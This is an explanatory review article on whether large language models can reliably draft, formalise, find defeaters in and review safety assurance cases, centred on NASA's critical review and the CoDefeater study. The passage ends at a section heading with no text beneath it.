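# Can large language models reliably do system assurance work? What critical reviews found and what remains untested

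## Assurance cases and the jobs proposed for language models

System assurance is the engineering work of showing that a system, such as an aircraft, a railway signal or an insulin pump, is safe, secure or reliable enough to use. Its main product is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system has a required property in a stated use. Assurance cases about safety or security are called safety cases or security cases. Since about 2023, researchers have proposed giving parts of this work to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text from patterns in a very large body of writing. Engineers disagree about whether the models can do it reliably, and much of the disagreement is about what the work consists of.

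### Who writes a case, and what it decides

The company that builds a system normally writes the assurance case and reviews it first. A certification authority then decides whether to accept it, usually before the system goes into use. According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), the authority looks for major flaws in the reasoning or weaknesses in the evidence. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other machines, is a typical example. It prepared a case for the operating system in 2010 and every year from 2012 to 2016. Each case satisfied the auditors, who issued certificates against IEC 61508 (a general standard for safety-related electronics) and, from 2013, against ISO 26262 (its counterpart for road vehicles).

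*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why it is impractical to establish the safety of a critical system by testing alone. A commercial aircraft should suffer a catastrophic failure no more than about once in $10^9$ hours of flight. If all we know about a system is that it has run for $n$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run another $n$ hours without failing is only about even. Testing alone would therefore take around $10^9$ hours, or 115,000 years, and even a thousand copies running side by side would need more than a century. Engineers reduce the testing needed by studying the design until they have good reason to think it contains few faults or none. Given that prior confidence, $n$ hours without failure support a forecast of roughly $10n$ more. This would still require $10^8$ hours of testing, so engineers also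 spread the task over the life of the system. For the first year of service, when only a few copies are in use, they might need confidence for only about $10^5$ hours, which takes $10^4$ hours of testing. Each year without a failure then supports the forecast for the next. This approach depends on the engineers' prior confidence in the design, and they set out the reasons for that confidence in the assurance case.

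### Claims, evidence, inferences and defeaters

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is an observation, measurement or analysis that bears on a claim, such as a test report or a proof about a piece of code. An inference is the step from evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim. These steps link together to form the assurance argument, which runs from the evidence at the bottom to one main claim at the top.

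*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) explains assurance cases using adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and slows it down behind other traffic. The small example below is similar but invented, and a real case would be far larger.

| Label | Part | Content |
|---|---|---|
| M | Main claim | With cruise control on, the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. |
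| K | Context | Motorways, wet or dry, at 30 to 130 km/h. A "safe distance" is a gap that lets the car stop without a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes at full force. |
| C1 | Subclaim | The radar measures the gap to the vehicle ahead to within one metre. |
| E1 | Evidence for C1 | A report of track tests comparing radar readings with the true distance. |
| C2 | Subclaim | Given a correct measurement, the software orders enough braking, early enough, to hold the safe distance. |
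| E2 | Evidence for C2 | Simulation results and an analysis of the code. |
| C3 | Subclaim | The brakes deliver the deceleration that the software orders. |
| E3 | Evidence for C3 | Brake test records from wet and dry roads. |
| D1 | Defeater | All the track tests in E1 took place in dry weather. In heavy spray the radar may report a longer gap than the real one. |

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of an argument, whether a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. D1 is an undercutting defeater because it attacks an inference. Every number in the test report E1 may be right, and C1 may still be false on a wet motorway. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is a British body whose working group maintains the most widely used notation for these arguments. Its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) gives an example in which the premise is that a vehicle is doing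 80 mph and the conclusion is that its driver is breaking the speed limit. If the vehicle turns out to be on a private road, the premise is still true but the conclusion no longer follows.

A rebutting defeater directly contradicts the claim. If a trial car with cruise control on had closed to within three metres of a lorry at speed, the log of that drive would rebut M, however strong C1, C2 and C3 were. *A PRISMA-driven systematic mapping study on system assurance weakeners* (Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) also lists undermining defeaters, which cast doubt on the evidence itself. Here, that might be the discovery that the instrument used to measure the true distances in E1 was miscalibrated.

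The vocabulary is not fully settled. Elsewhere in the same SCSC standard, "rebuttal" means a challenge by counter-argument and "undercutting" means one from additional facts, whichever part of the argument it targets. The editors acknowledge the inconsistency and promise to fix it in the next version. Yu and colleagues follow the second usage, so two papers that count "undercutting defeaters" may be counting different things.

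*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out one procedure for handling a recorded defeater such as D1. Until the engineers investigate D1, C1 counts as unsupported, and so does M above it. They might then test the radar in spray. If its reading stays within a metre of the true gap, they have refuted D1, and they can keep it in the file for the next person who has the same worry. If the radar fails, they have confirmed D1 and must either change something, perhaps by adding a second sensor or narrowing the context K to dry roads, or accept D1 as a residual risk if they judge it small enough.

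### Three ways of setting an argument out

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, draws the argument as a diagram. Rectangles hold claims, called "goals", and circles hold references to evidence, called "solutions". A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which briefly explains how the lower goals support the higher one, and "context" boxes fix the meaning and scope of the terms. In GSN, the cruise-control argument would have M at the top, K to one side, and beneath M a strategy such as "argument over sensing, deciding and braking", leading down to C1, C2 and C3. The rules forbid loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself. According to the SCSC standard, drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish that it is true.

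Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) serves much the same purpose with three kinds of element. Its "argument" explains why the evidence or subclaims justify the claim above, so it is similar to a GSN strategy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees as a simplified form of GSN.

Eliminative argumentation starts with the reasons a claim might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein wanted a principled way to decide how much confidence a case deserves, and in *Eliminative Induction* they proposed that confidence should grow as reasons for doubt are removed. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". An engineer using the method asks how M could be false, writes down every answer as a defeater, and then tries to remove the defeaters one by one. D1 would be part of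 the main structure from the start, whereas a conventional case might have no place for it. QNX moved to this approach for its 2018 certification.

### Where the argument sits in the engineering

Most of the content of an assurance case comes from work that engineers do before anyone drafts the argument. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA reviewed the proposals for language models and found their usefulness undemonstrated. They draw the process as a chain of six boxes: development planning, hazard analysis, safety requirements, design, development assurance and, last, the safety argument. People generate and review the contents of every box.

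Hazard analysis is the search for ways the system could cause harm. In HAZOP, an established method, engineers take each output of the system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Engineers who ask this about the cruise control will soon find that the radar reading could be wrong in spray. Other hazards involve no malfunction. For example, a car can cut in from the next lane and leave too short a gap even though the radar, software and brakes all behave as designed.

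The engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards, for instance that the car must restore a safe gap within a set number of seconds after a cut-in. Then they design and build the system. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the verification that follows into three tasks. Engineers must show that the specification meets the requirements, that the finished product meets the specification, and that anything extra in the product (an unused part of a software library, say) does no harm. If they discover a new hazard during construction, they return to the requirements.

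The argument then brings all this together. None of the three subclaims in the table deals with the cut-in. If the hazard analysis had missed it, a perfectly written argument over the known hazards would miss it too. The SCSC standard gives an example of this dependence, in which a strategy of arguing that the engineers have eliminated every hazard rests on the assumption that "All credible hazards have been identified". Writing the argument down is a small part of the work, although deciding what can honestly be claimed takes a good deal of thought. The writing can also start before the end of a project, and the standard recommends reviewing the argument in stages throughout because a bad strategy is easier to fix early.

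### The jobs people want to hand over

Language models appeal because assurance work is slow and error-prone. According to Yu and colleagues, the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, and writing and maintaining a large case by hand can take months. Shahandashti and colleagues cite an earlier catalogue of 33 common fallacies in safety arguments, from circular reasoning to the omission of key evidence. Engineers who have spent years on a design are prone to confirmation bias about it. Reviewers usually know the system less well than the author does and may have to extract the argument from the documents before they can judge it. In the 14 works that Graydon and Lehman surveyed, better results were the most common motive for using language models, well ahead of cost.

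Four jobs come up repeatedly: drafting the argument, finding defeaters, translating claims into logic, and reviewing a finished case. (Viger adds a few more, such as matching evidence to claims and working out which parts of a case a design change affects.) "Reliably" has to mean something different for each job, but it must always cover systems that are new to the model, at a measured error rate that can be compared with that of the people who do the job now. What counts as reliable also depends on how the output is used. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, distinguishes tools whose output goes into the delivered product from tools that play an ancillary role in development, and a similar distinction seems sensible here. A draft that an engineer will check line by line can contain more errors than a review that an authority will rely on.

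Drafting is the most literal of the four jobs. *SmartGSN* (2024) presents a tool meant to speed up first drafts so that engineers can spend their time refining them. The user supplies information about the system and an argument pattern, which is a reusable template with blanks, and a language model fills in the blanks. For the cruise control, a reliable drafter would cite E1 only if the report exists and bears on C1, and would cover every hazard on the list, including the cut-in. Where there was no evidence, it would leave the gap visible, which GSN does with a hollow diamond under the undeveloped goal. A draft can follow all the rules of the notation and still do none of these things.

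The proposal to have models look for defeaters dates from at least 2023, when *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* pointed out that eliminative argumentation does not guarantee that engineers will think of every relevant doubt. *CoDefeater* (2024) pursued the same idea, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to grade the models' output. The model reads part of a case and lists possible doubts, and engineers decide which ones matter. A model can be unreliable in two ways, by missing doubts or by raising worthless ones. Viger's example of a worthless doubt is that there might be an unconsidered factor somewhere in the case, which is true of every case and gives engineers nothing to act on. D1, by contrast, names a test report, a missing condition and a way for the radar to be wrong. Misses are much harder to count,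 because nobody has a complete list of the defeaters in a real argument.

Formalisation means translating claims from ordinary language into logic that a program can check. Take C2. Write $m(t)$ for the gap in metres that the radar reports at time $t$, $s(t)$ for the safe distance, $b(t)$ for the braking that the software orders and $r(t)$ for the braking needed. With a margin of five metres and a tenth of a second to react, C2 might become, for every $t$,

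$$m(t) < s(t) + 5 \;\Rightarrow\; b(t + 0.1) \ge r(t).$$

A program can test a model of the software against that formula, but it can't check whether the formula means the same as the sentence. Somebody has to decide whether a tenth of a second is the right reading of "early enough". Suppose the language model had also put the true gap where the measured gap $m(t)$ belongs. The formula would look almost identical, but a proof of it would assume, without stating it, that the radar is accurate, and D1 would drop out of the analysis. A reliable translator preserves the sentence's meaning, including the parts left vague, or flags those parts for a person to settle.

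Reviewing was the last of these jobs to be proposed. Yu and colleagues, who proposed it in 2025, found no earlier work that used language models to review assurance cases. The model reads a finished case and reports its flaws. The SCSC standard divides this task into stages, from understanding the argument to attacking it. A reliable reviewer would rarely pass a case with a serious flaw and would raise few complaints about a sound one. This is difficult because serious flaws are often omissions. Without the last row of the table, the cruise-control argument would look complete, because each of the three remaining subclaims has evidence. To find the flaw, a reviewer would have to notice that the context includes wet roads, wonder how the radar performs in those conditions, and check the test report to see what the weather was.

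## The NASA review's case that usefulness has not been demonstrated

By 2025 two American agencies had taken an interest in automating certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft, had published an AI safety roadmap with a passage on generating certification documents automatically. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was running a programme called ARCOS (Automated Rapid Certification of Software). *Assurance 2.0 and Clarisssa tool chain* (Bloomfield, 2024) presented the work of one team DARPA funded. Graydon and Lehman, who work on safety-critical avionics at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, wanted to know "whether there was any science behind the buzz". NASA published their report in March 2025, and they presented it that May.

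The NASA reviewers put the burden of proof on the people proposing the tools. Digitpatrox's press column *NASA finds generative AI can't be trusted* quotes their report at length. They argue that just as nobody would put a system that could kill people into service without a safety analysis, regulators should not allow a tool into safety engineering or certification without acceptable reasons to think it is fit for use. They therefore searched the published literature for those reasons.

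### Fourteen works, eight of them with a test

Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on language models and assurance arguments: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. (Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, gives the number as 42 or more, but the reviewers themselves counted 14.) Seven proposed generating arguments or parts of arguments, six proposed generating defeaters and four proposed formalisation, with some proposing more than one of these. Twelve cited better results as a motive, and six cited lower cost.

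Only eight of the 14 works described a study of efficacy, or how well the model did the job. The obvious way to test whether a model would improve on engineers' current results is to have engineers do the job with and without it and compare. The studies mostly ran other kinds of tests, which Graydon and Lehman sort into knowledge checks, replication checks and comparisons between models or prompts. Some works included more than one of these.

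Four works used knowledge checks, which are quizzes about notation. One group asked a model 13 questions, such as how many elements a goal structure has and whether a parent element can have several children. It also set six small drawing tasks, such as producing a sample goal connected to two subgoals. A model that failed such a quiz would be no use for drafting in GSN, but a pass means much less, because the answers are in manuals that anyone can read online and that were very probably in the model's training data.

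Graydon and Lehman also accuse these studies of reification, the fallacy of treating an abstraction as the thing itself. They illustrate the point with a joke after the painter René Magritte, a French caption that reads "this is not an aeroplane", and with a slide that says three times that a safety argument is not a big tree. In the cruise-control example, a diagram with the main claim M at the top and only C1 (the radar) and C2 (the software) beneath it would be good GSN even though it left out the brakes.

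In a replication check, experimenters give a model a task that people have already done and score how closely its output matches theirs. Six works did this with argument fragments or defeaters. This is closer to the real job than a quiz is, because the model has to produce part of an actual argument. A good score shows that the model can produce something similar to what certain people wrote on one occasion, but not that those people were right or thorough, or that the model could do the same for a system nobody has written about.

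Comparative studies run the same kind of test on several models, or on several ways of prompting one model, to see which does best. The ranking is useful to somebody building a tool, but even the top-ranked option can be too poor to use. The scores also measure how closely the output resembles an existing answer, so any fault in that replication check affects the comparison too. If one model has seen the answers in training and the others haven't, it will have an unfair advantage in the ranking.

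### CoDefeater and the Large Hadron Collider

Most of the evidence therefore depends on replication checks, and *CoDefeater* is the one that Graydon and Lehman use as their example. A team at Iowa State University carried it out, with NASA funding. Their main test case was the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. The collider's beams carry enough energy to damage the machine, and the protection system has to get rid of an unstable beam before it does so. Other engineers had already written an assurance case for the system by eliminative argumentation, so it came with a list of recorded defeaters. The team extracted 61 claims and 103 defeaters. (Graydon and Lehman give the number of claims as 58.)

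The team used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They instructed it to act as an expert safety analyst and find all the unique defeaters for each claim. They gave it each claim in a separate prompt so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The model received no description of the collider, no evidence from the case and no worked example of a defeater.

Two members of the team then compared the model's answers with the defeaters in the original case, and coded the result as a complete match, a partial match or no match. If one of them thought a match complete and the other thought it partial, they recorded it as partial. In the one instance where they disagreed about whether there was any match at all, they discarded the item. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

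$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Theirs was 0.81, which is high. However, the paper describes the calculation as the last step, after the two had met to discuss and finalise their codes. If they did work in that order, the figure overstates how well they agreed independently.

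The team repeated the test on a smaller case of their own, about whether a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission. It had 6 claims and 20 defeaters, which one team member who knew the field had supplied. In both cases the model completely matched more than half of the human defeaters, partially matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. The paper reports 17 misses, about 14% of the 123 defeaters in the two cases combined.

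Those are good scores for an old model that had only a single sentence to work from. When the team went through the misses, they noticed that the model did poorly on defeaters that question an assumption buried in the claim. According to one claim in the collider case, the controllers that give the beam permission to circulate will withdraw that permission and trigger a beam dump only if they detect the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts, but not the model, questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor. A stray signal at a similar frequency might be mistaken for it, and the system would go on reporting that the beam had permission.

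### What the scores leave out

The collider claims had 103 defeaters between them, or about 1.7 each. The model, on the other hand, could list as many doubts as it liked, and every extra item was another chance of a match. Two different quantities matter here:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{human defeaters matched}}{\text{all human defeaters}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{worthwhile suggestions}}{\text{all suggestions}}.$$

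*CoDefeater* measures recall but gives no figure for precision. It notes that the model produced redundant and far-fetched suggestions, including defeaters about budget constraints. An engineer who has to read the whole list needs to know how many bad suggestions to expect for each good one.

Some matches were also easy to get. To show how the model adds useful detail, the team pairs a human defeater, "Unless there are incorrect readings", with the model's suggestion that the sensors might be badly calibrated. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies to nearly every claim that rests on a measurement. By contrast, D1, the defeater in the cruise-control example, depends on the specific fact that all the track tests took place in dry weather. A model given only the claim about the radar could suggest that rain might matter, but it could not establish that nobody had tested in the rain, because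 that fact is in the test report.

Graydon and Lehman raise five objections that bear on replication checks, and they do not all hit *CoDefeater* equally hard.

The NASA reviewers also raise the problem of contamination, the presence of a test's answers in the model's training data. They say the examples in these studies came from papers older than the models' training cut-off dates, so a model might be reproducing what it had read. This seems to be wrong for *CoDefeater*. The publications it cites on the collider argument date from 2023, while OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of GPT-3.5-turbo's training data. The drone case was the team's own recent work. Older technical writing about the collider may have helped the model a little, but it's hard to see how the model could have memorised the defeaters. Contamination is a bigger problem for anyone repeating the experiment now. The collider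 argument has been in print for years, and the team put the drone case online with its defeaters, so a good score from a current model on either case would be hard to interpret.

Graydon and Lehman also object that the examples are small and come from academic papers. Certifying an aircraft involves much that such papers never mention. They list four of the standards involved: ARP4754B on the development of aircraft systems, ARP4761A on safety assessment, DO-178C on software and DO-254 on electronic hardware. It is unfair to call the collider example a toy, because the collider is a real machine with a real assurance case. But the model saw 61 separate sentences and never had to deal with the case as a whole. The collider study's team say they studied single claims, and they leave combinations of claims, and whether the evidence answers a defeater, to future work.

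A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows the right answer. Some of the studies reported that a model had not produced the "right number" of defeaters, and Graydon and Lehman ask what the right number would be. A list that human analysts wrote is only what those analysts thought of. If they missed something, a model that missed it too gets full marks, and a model that found it gets nothing. The second half of *CoDefeater* shows that this can happen. The team kept asking the model for more doubts about the drone's battery, and it came up with five that they had not listed and that they judged feasible:

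- a component on board fails and drains the battery;
- an emergency elsewhere forces a longer flight;
- the drone misses a waypoint and has to go back;
- repeated attempts to recover a lost GPS signal use up power;
- the drone has to keep dodging some outside interference.

For the last of these, the model gave the example of bird attacks, which the team say are dangerous and happen quite often. A score for likeness to an answer key can therefore understate a model's usefulness as well as overstate it. One alternative is to ask engineers what they think of the suggestions. A University of Toronto group took this approach in a talk to the Software Certification Consortium (2025), using the model's defeaters as questions for engineers to review.

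The five battery doubts are all ways the battery could run down, and none is a flaw in anyone's reasoning. Graydon and Lehman noticed the same thing in other published examples, where a "defeater" is often just a failure condition such as a loss of power. System safety analysis is already supposed to find failure conditions. If the model is repeating that analysis, someone needs to find out whether it adds anything to the established methods, and at what cost. If it is supposed to replace part of the analysis, it has to be at least as good as that part.

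The last objection is that language models haven't been compared with enough alternatives. Graydon and Lehman say that a tool is adequate only if it works at least as well as the other options, which include more than an unaided engineer. If language models absorb patterns of defeaters from their training data, somebody could write those patterns down and give them to engineers as a checklist. This is a serious alternative to *CoDefeater*. Suppose an engineer applied a checklist of ten entries, such as a miscalibrated sensor, a lost signal, a power failure and a maintenance error, to each of the 61 claims. The checklist would probably match a fair number of the 103 defeaters at least partially. The model might do much better, but the experiment didn't make this comparison. A checklist would also be cheap, give the same entries every time, and be short enough for a regulator to read.

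Adelard mention further difficulties from the NASA report, including the subjectivity of assessors, the shortage of specimen arguments with full system details, and the randomness of the models' output. All of these affect *CoDefeater* to some degree. Two members of the team that proposed the method scored its output, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much the answers vary. However, the team presented it as a preliminary study of whether the idea deserved more work, and it served that purpose well enough.

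### Text produced without regard for truth

Besides pointing out missing evidence, Graydon and Lehman draw on philosophy for a reason to expect trouble. In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits the occasion without caring whether it is true. In 2024 Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense, because the program generates plausible text by the same process whether the result is true or false. They consider the usual word for its errors, "hallucinations", misleading because it suggests a malfunction in a system that normally perceives the truth.

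The NASA report takes this view, describing language models as "machines that BS, not machines that think" in a passage that Digitpatrox reproduces. It adds that a tool would have to automate thinking to improve safety or save money. Lehman has since taken the idea to a wider audience in a seminar talk, *LLMs Are BS*. The abstract describes chatbots as seamlessly blending true and false statements, and says the talk will offer advice on how society should moderate its dealings with them.

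Graydon and Lehman give the example of a Google search for safety cases for "PES", which in this field normally stands for programmable electronic systems. Google's AI summary expanded this as "Personal Protective Equipment". It gave a respectable outline of what a safety case contains, then ended with advice about masks, gloves and full body suits. The whole answer read equally smoothly, so a reader who did not know the abbreviation would have had no warning of the error.

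The report argues that a language model reproduces patterns from its training data, which is different from understanding principles or knowing where they stop applying. The model should therefore do worst on unusual cases and repeat mistakes that are common in the texts it learned from. The report's example, again from Digitpatrox, is a Lotus sports car that can travel underwater. If a model had learned from ordinary automotive safety arguments, many of them would have relied on the industry's standard ratings for protection against water. A human engineer would see at once that those ratings might not be good enough for a submersible, but according to the report a model would not, because it does not reason from principles. This weakness would matter because the danger in a system often comes from its unusual features.

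There are two good replies to this. The first is that output produced without regard for truth can still be useful if somebody tests it. The prompt words in a HAZOP hazard analysis, such as "late" and "absent", generate questions without regard for truth. Most of the questions lead nowhere, and the method works because engineers examine each one. Communications of the ACM's *In Large Language Models We Trust* makes a similar point about machines in general, none of which can care about anything. Manufacturers test computer chips at rising clock speeds and warn users in the specifications not to exceed the speeds at which errors start to appear. The article says this practice is harder to apply to language models, because they present fabricated answers with the same authority as correct ones. Nobody has a specification for how unusual a system can be before a model's answers about it become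 unreliable.

This reply helps more with some tasks than others. An engineer can dismiss a worthless defeater in a minute or two, and the assurance case is no worse for it. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, suggests a similar division of labour, in which a model is free to be creative and people evaluate its output by proof, reasoning or simulation. A false sentence in a drafted argument is more dangerous, because it is written to persuade and looks just like the true ones. If a model reviews a finished case and wrongly passes it, there may be no later step to catch the mistake. The argument from indifference therefore seems strong against unsupervised drafting and reviewing, but fairly weak against using models to generate doubts.

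The second reply is that the models in these studies are out of date. GPT-3.5-turbo dates from March 2023, and several generations of much stronger models have followed. The claim that a model cannot notice when the usual reasoning fails is a prediction about behaviour, so it should be judged by experiment. It seemed more plausible in early 2025 than it does now that language models have produced new mathematical proofs that computers have checked step by step. A model that is excellent at mathematics could still miss something odd about a car, so the claim would have to be tested on unfamiliar systems. The submersible Lotus is no longer suitable because the example has been public since March 2025.

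Frankfurt's distinction also matters less to the argument than it first appears to. Graydon and Lehman conclude from it that people must supervise the output, which defenders of indifferent sources also propose. Both sides want testing, but they disagree about whether engineers can do it well enough and whether any saving would remain afterwards.

### Supervision, cost and learning by doing

If a model takes over the writing, the people who write now will have to check its text instead. Graydon and Lehman insist on judging the performance of the model and its supervisors together. Human error alone doesn't show that automation will help, because checking a machine's text is a different task from writing one's own, and nobody knows how well engineers do it. They worry that using the tool could push people out of the loop or tempt them to take shortcuts to be more productive. They present no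 measurements of these effects and call for experiments on human performance.

The reviewers are just as doubtful about the savings. Cost was a motive in six of the 14 works, but they think the expensive part of an assurance argument is gathering the data and thinking about it. They ask, "How much can you save by automating away some typing?" The question is fair but a little unfair to the proposals, because with a safety case as large as the one for air traffic control, a good deal of the effort must go into finding, cross-referencing and updating material, which is neither typing nor deep thought. The review's figures don't separate these kinds of effort, so how much could be saved is unknown.

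One alternative to experiments is to use the tools and see what happens, which the report grants is how the early aviation industry often worked. The passage printed by Digitpatrox raises two problems with this. An unproven method is hard to justify where a familiar one exists, except perhaps in applications where a failure would do little harm. Operators also monitor those applications less closely, so the safest places to try the tools give the poorest feedback on whether they work. For example, an error in the safety case of a minor industrial sensor could go unnoticed for the whole life of the product.

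### Fourteen open questions

Graydon and Lehman go through the safety process and identify 14 things that a language model might affect, for better or worse. They list these in the order of the process, but the table sorts them by subject.

| Subject | What the use of a model might affect |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. The design of the system |
| Evidence | 2. The quality of the argument's citations of evidence |
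| | 3. Recognising when a quirk of the system calls for different evidence |
| | 4. Noticing counter-evidence |
| | 5. Seeking more evidence when it is necessary or available |
| Argument quality | 6. The readability of the argument |
| | 7. The readability of its text |
| | 8. Its familiarity to readers |
| | 9. Following best practices |
| | 10. Arguing to the right depth |
| | 11. Noticing counter-arguments |
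| Oversight | 12. Oversight of the system's design |
| | 13. Assessment of the argument |
| Cost | 14. The total cost of certification |

The studies in the review directly address very few of these questions. Knowledge checks are somewhat relevant to question 9, since following best practice requires knowing the notation. *CoDefeater* is relevant to question 11 and, through the doubts about the battery, slightly relevant to question 1. It doesn't address the four questions about evidence, because the model was given no evidence.

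Several of the answers could favour the models. Language models write clearly and keep to conventions, so an argument drafted by one may well be easier to read than an engineer's (questions 6 to 9). But reviewers who see a familiar pattern may read faster and pay less attention to where a system departs from it, as the submersible car does. A better result on question 8 might then lead to a worse one on question 13.

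Question 1 belongs in a list about documents because people often discover problems in a design while trying to argue that it is safe. An engineer who can't find sound evidence that the radar works in spray may add a second sensor. If a model writes that part of the argument instead, perhaps citing the dry-weather test report, the car goes into production with one sensor. Measures of text quality would not detect that difference.

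### Not shown to work, or shown not to work

Graydon and Lehman conclude that studies so far "have not demonstrated efficacy" and that assurance tools based on language models remain experimental. They ran no experiment of their own, so they could not have shown that the tools fail. They also warn that there are good reasons to think the idea might reduce safety or fail to lower costs, based on the arguments about indifference to truth and about supervision.

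A column on Digitpatrox overstates the review's finding. Its headline says generative AI can't be trusted, and its text describes the report as finding the technology unreliable for critical research. The review covered only 14 works on assurance arguments and found that they did not demonstrate the technology's usefulness for that work.

The review is right on that narrower point, because a replication check with no measure of precision and no rival method can't show that a tool is useful to engineers, however high the score. Graydon and Lehman also say there is no evidence of an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any domain. This was correct for full arguments, but it would be too harsh for the smaller job of suggesting doubts. *CoDefeater* provides some evidence of usefulness there, though not much. A weak model with one sentence of context reproduced most of what human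 analysts had written down about an unfamiliar machine, and people who knew the subject accepted five suggestions it then made about a drone.

Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools and has an obvious interest in the outcome, replied directly to the review in August 2025. In *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development*, Kirilenko (2025) concedes most of the case, agreeing that a qualified person must build the assurance argument and sign it off. He says Parasoft will treat its own work in this area as experimental until there is independent proof of the safety and cost benefits. He proposes limiting what the model does. Conventional tools would analyse the code and select the findings that matter, and a model running on the company's own computers would then put those findings into the required form, linking each statement to the raw evidence. He imagines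 a model condensing a 50,000-line analysis report into ten defect patterns in 45 seconds.

Links to evidence would make invented citations easier to catch, and the Google example shows why that is useful, but they wouldn't reveal omissions. The model has to leave out nearly everything to reduce 50,000 lines to ten patterns, and if it leaves out an important defect, every remaining link will still lead to a genuine test result. Kirilenko calls the time savings "very real" but gives no measurement, and also advises customers to check whether saving ten hours on sorting findings adds ten hours of oversight.

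Newer models don't change the review's verdict on the studies it examined, but they make that verdict less informative about the tools engineers could use today. *Culture Clashes* (2026), an analysis of language models across safety-critical systems engineering, reports that their capability has increased rapidly in recent years but that they are still prone to errors. It classifies their uses by how much autonomy the model has, how much effect its output has and how easily people can inspect that output. A regulator has reason enough to refuse a model's review of an aircraft's safety case if such reviews have not been shown to work. An engineer who wants a few extra doubts to consider before a design meeting risks much less by trying a model, and can discard the bad suggestions.

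## The case for using models to raise doubts that engineers then judge

One group of researchers bases its approach on this difference in risk. Torin Viger and Marsha Chechik work at the University of Toronto, and Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce work at Critical Systems Labs, a Vancouver company that assesses safety-critical software. They accept that language models make things up and can answer the same question differently each time, so they advise using them for tasks where such errors do little harm. Their main candidate is the search for defeaters.

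Viger illustrates the danger with an engineer who asks a model whether a vehicle's automated braking is safe at night. The model answers yes, because infrared sensors let the braking work in the dark. The vehicle has no infrared sensors, so an engineer who accepts the answer has a false reason for confidence. Suppose the engineer had asked for doubts instead, and the model had answered that the infrared sensors might ice up. The engineer would look for the sensors, find none and dismiss the doubt. Both answers refer to sensors that don't exist, but the second error wastes only a few minutes. Viger concludes that false defeaters lead to too much caution, which he does not regard as a safety problem.

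Engineers overlook defeaters because they have blind spots, believe in their own design or run out of time. A model can go through an assurance argument in seconds. If it occasionally raises a serious doubt that the team had missed, it could be worth using even if most of its suggestions are poor. This use doesn't require the model to understand the system, so it is compatible with most of what the NASA reviewers say about how language models work.

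### From a claim to a list of doubts

The group calls its method AI-supported eliminative argumentation, or AI-EA. It began as a proposal in *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, and the group built and tested a working version in 2024.

In the cruise-control example, an engineer might start with the main claim M, that the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The model receives M along with the subclaims beneath it. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reprint an output that places its flaw at "CHILD CLAIM 9", so the model was evidently working from a numbered list. It has to state each defeater in three parts: what the flaw is, where in the argument it lies, and why it matters. A good answer for the cruise control might be:

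- What: the argument does not consider how the radar performs in heavy spray.
- Where: C1, the claim that the radar measures the gap to within one metre.
- Why: the car will be used on wet roads, where spray could make the radar report a longer gap than the real one.

This doubt is close to D1 but weaker, because the model has not seen the test report. The engineer has to check the report. If the tests included spray, the engineer can record that and close the doubt. If they didn't, the doubt becomes D1, and the team deals with it like any other defeater. The model's question affects the car's safety only through what the engineers do in response.

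The three-part form is meant to exclude empty doubts, which have no "where" and no real "why". But Viger treats specificity as necessary, not sufficient. One of his example doubts is that the cruise-control case never considers whether the system can cope with incorrect sensor inputs, which would leave a particular claim about test objectives incomplete. This doubt is specific enough to check, but it would be wrong if another branch of the case dealt with incorrect inputs.

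Answering a specific doubt can take a lot of work. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) give an example from the assurance case they built by hand for the Large Hadron Collider's machine protection system. One claim was that a large graphite block would safely absorb the beam whenever the system dumped it. The engineers' own defeater was that a beam of high energy density might heat the block beyond its safe temperature. To answer it, they added a branch to the argument, with subclaims about how much heat the block can take and how it cools between dumps. They supported this with a protocol that stops an experiment from starting while the block may be too hot.

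### What the two evaluations found

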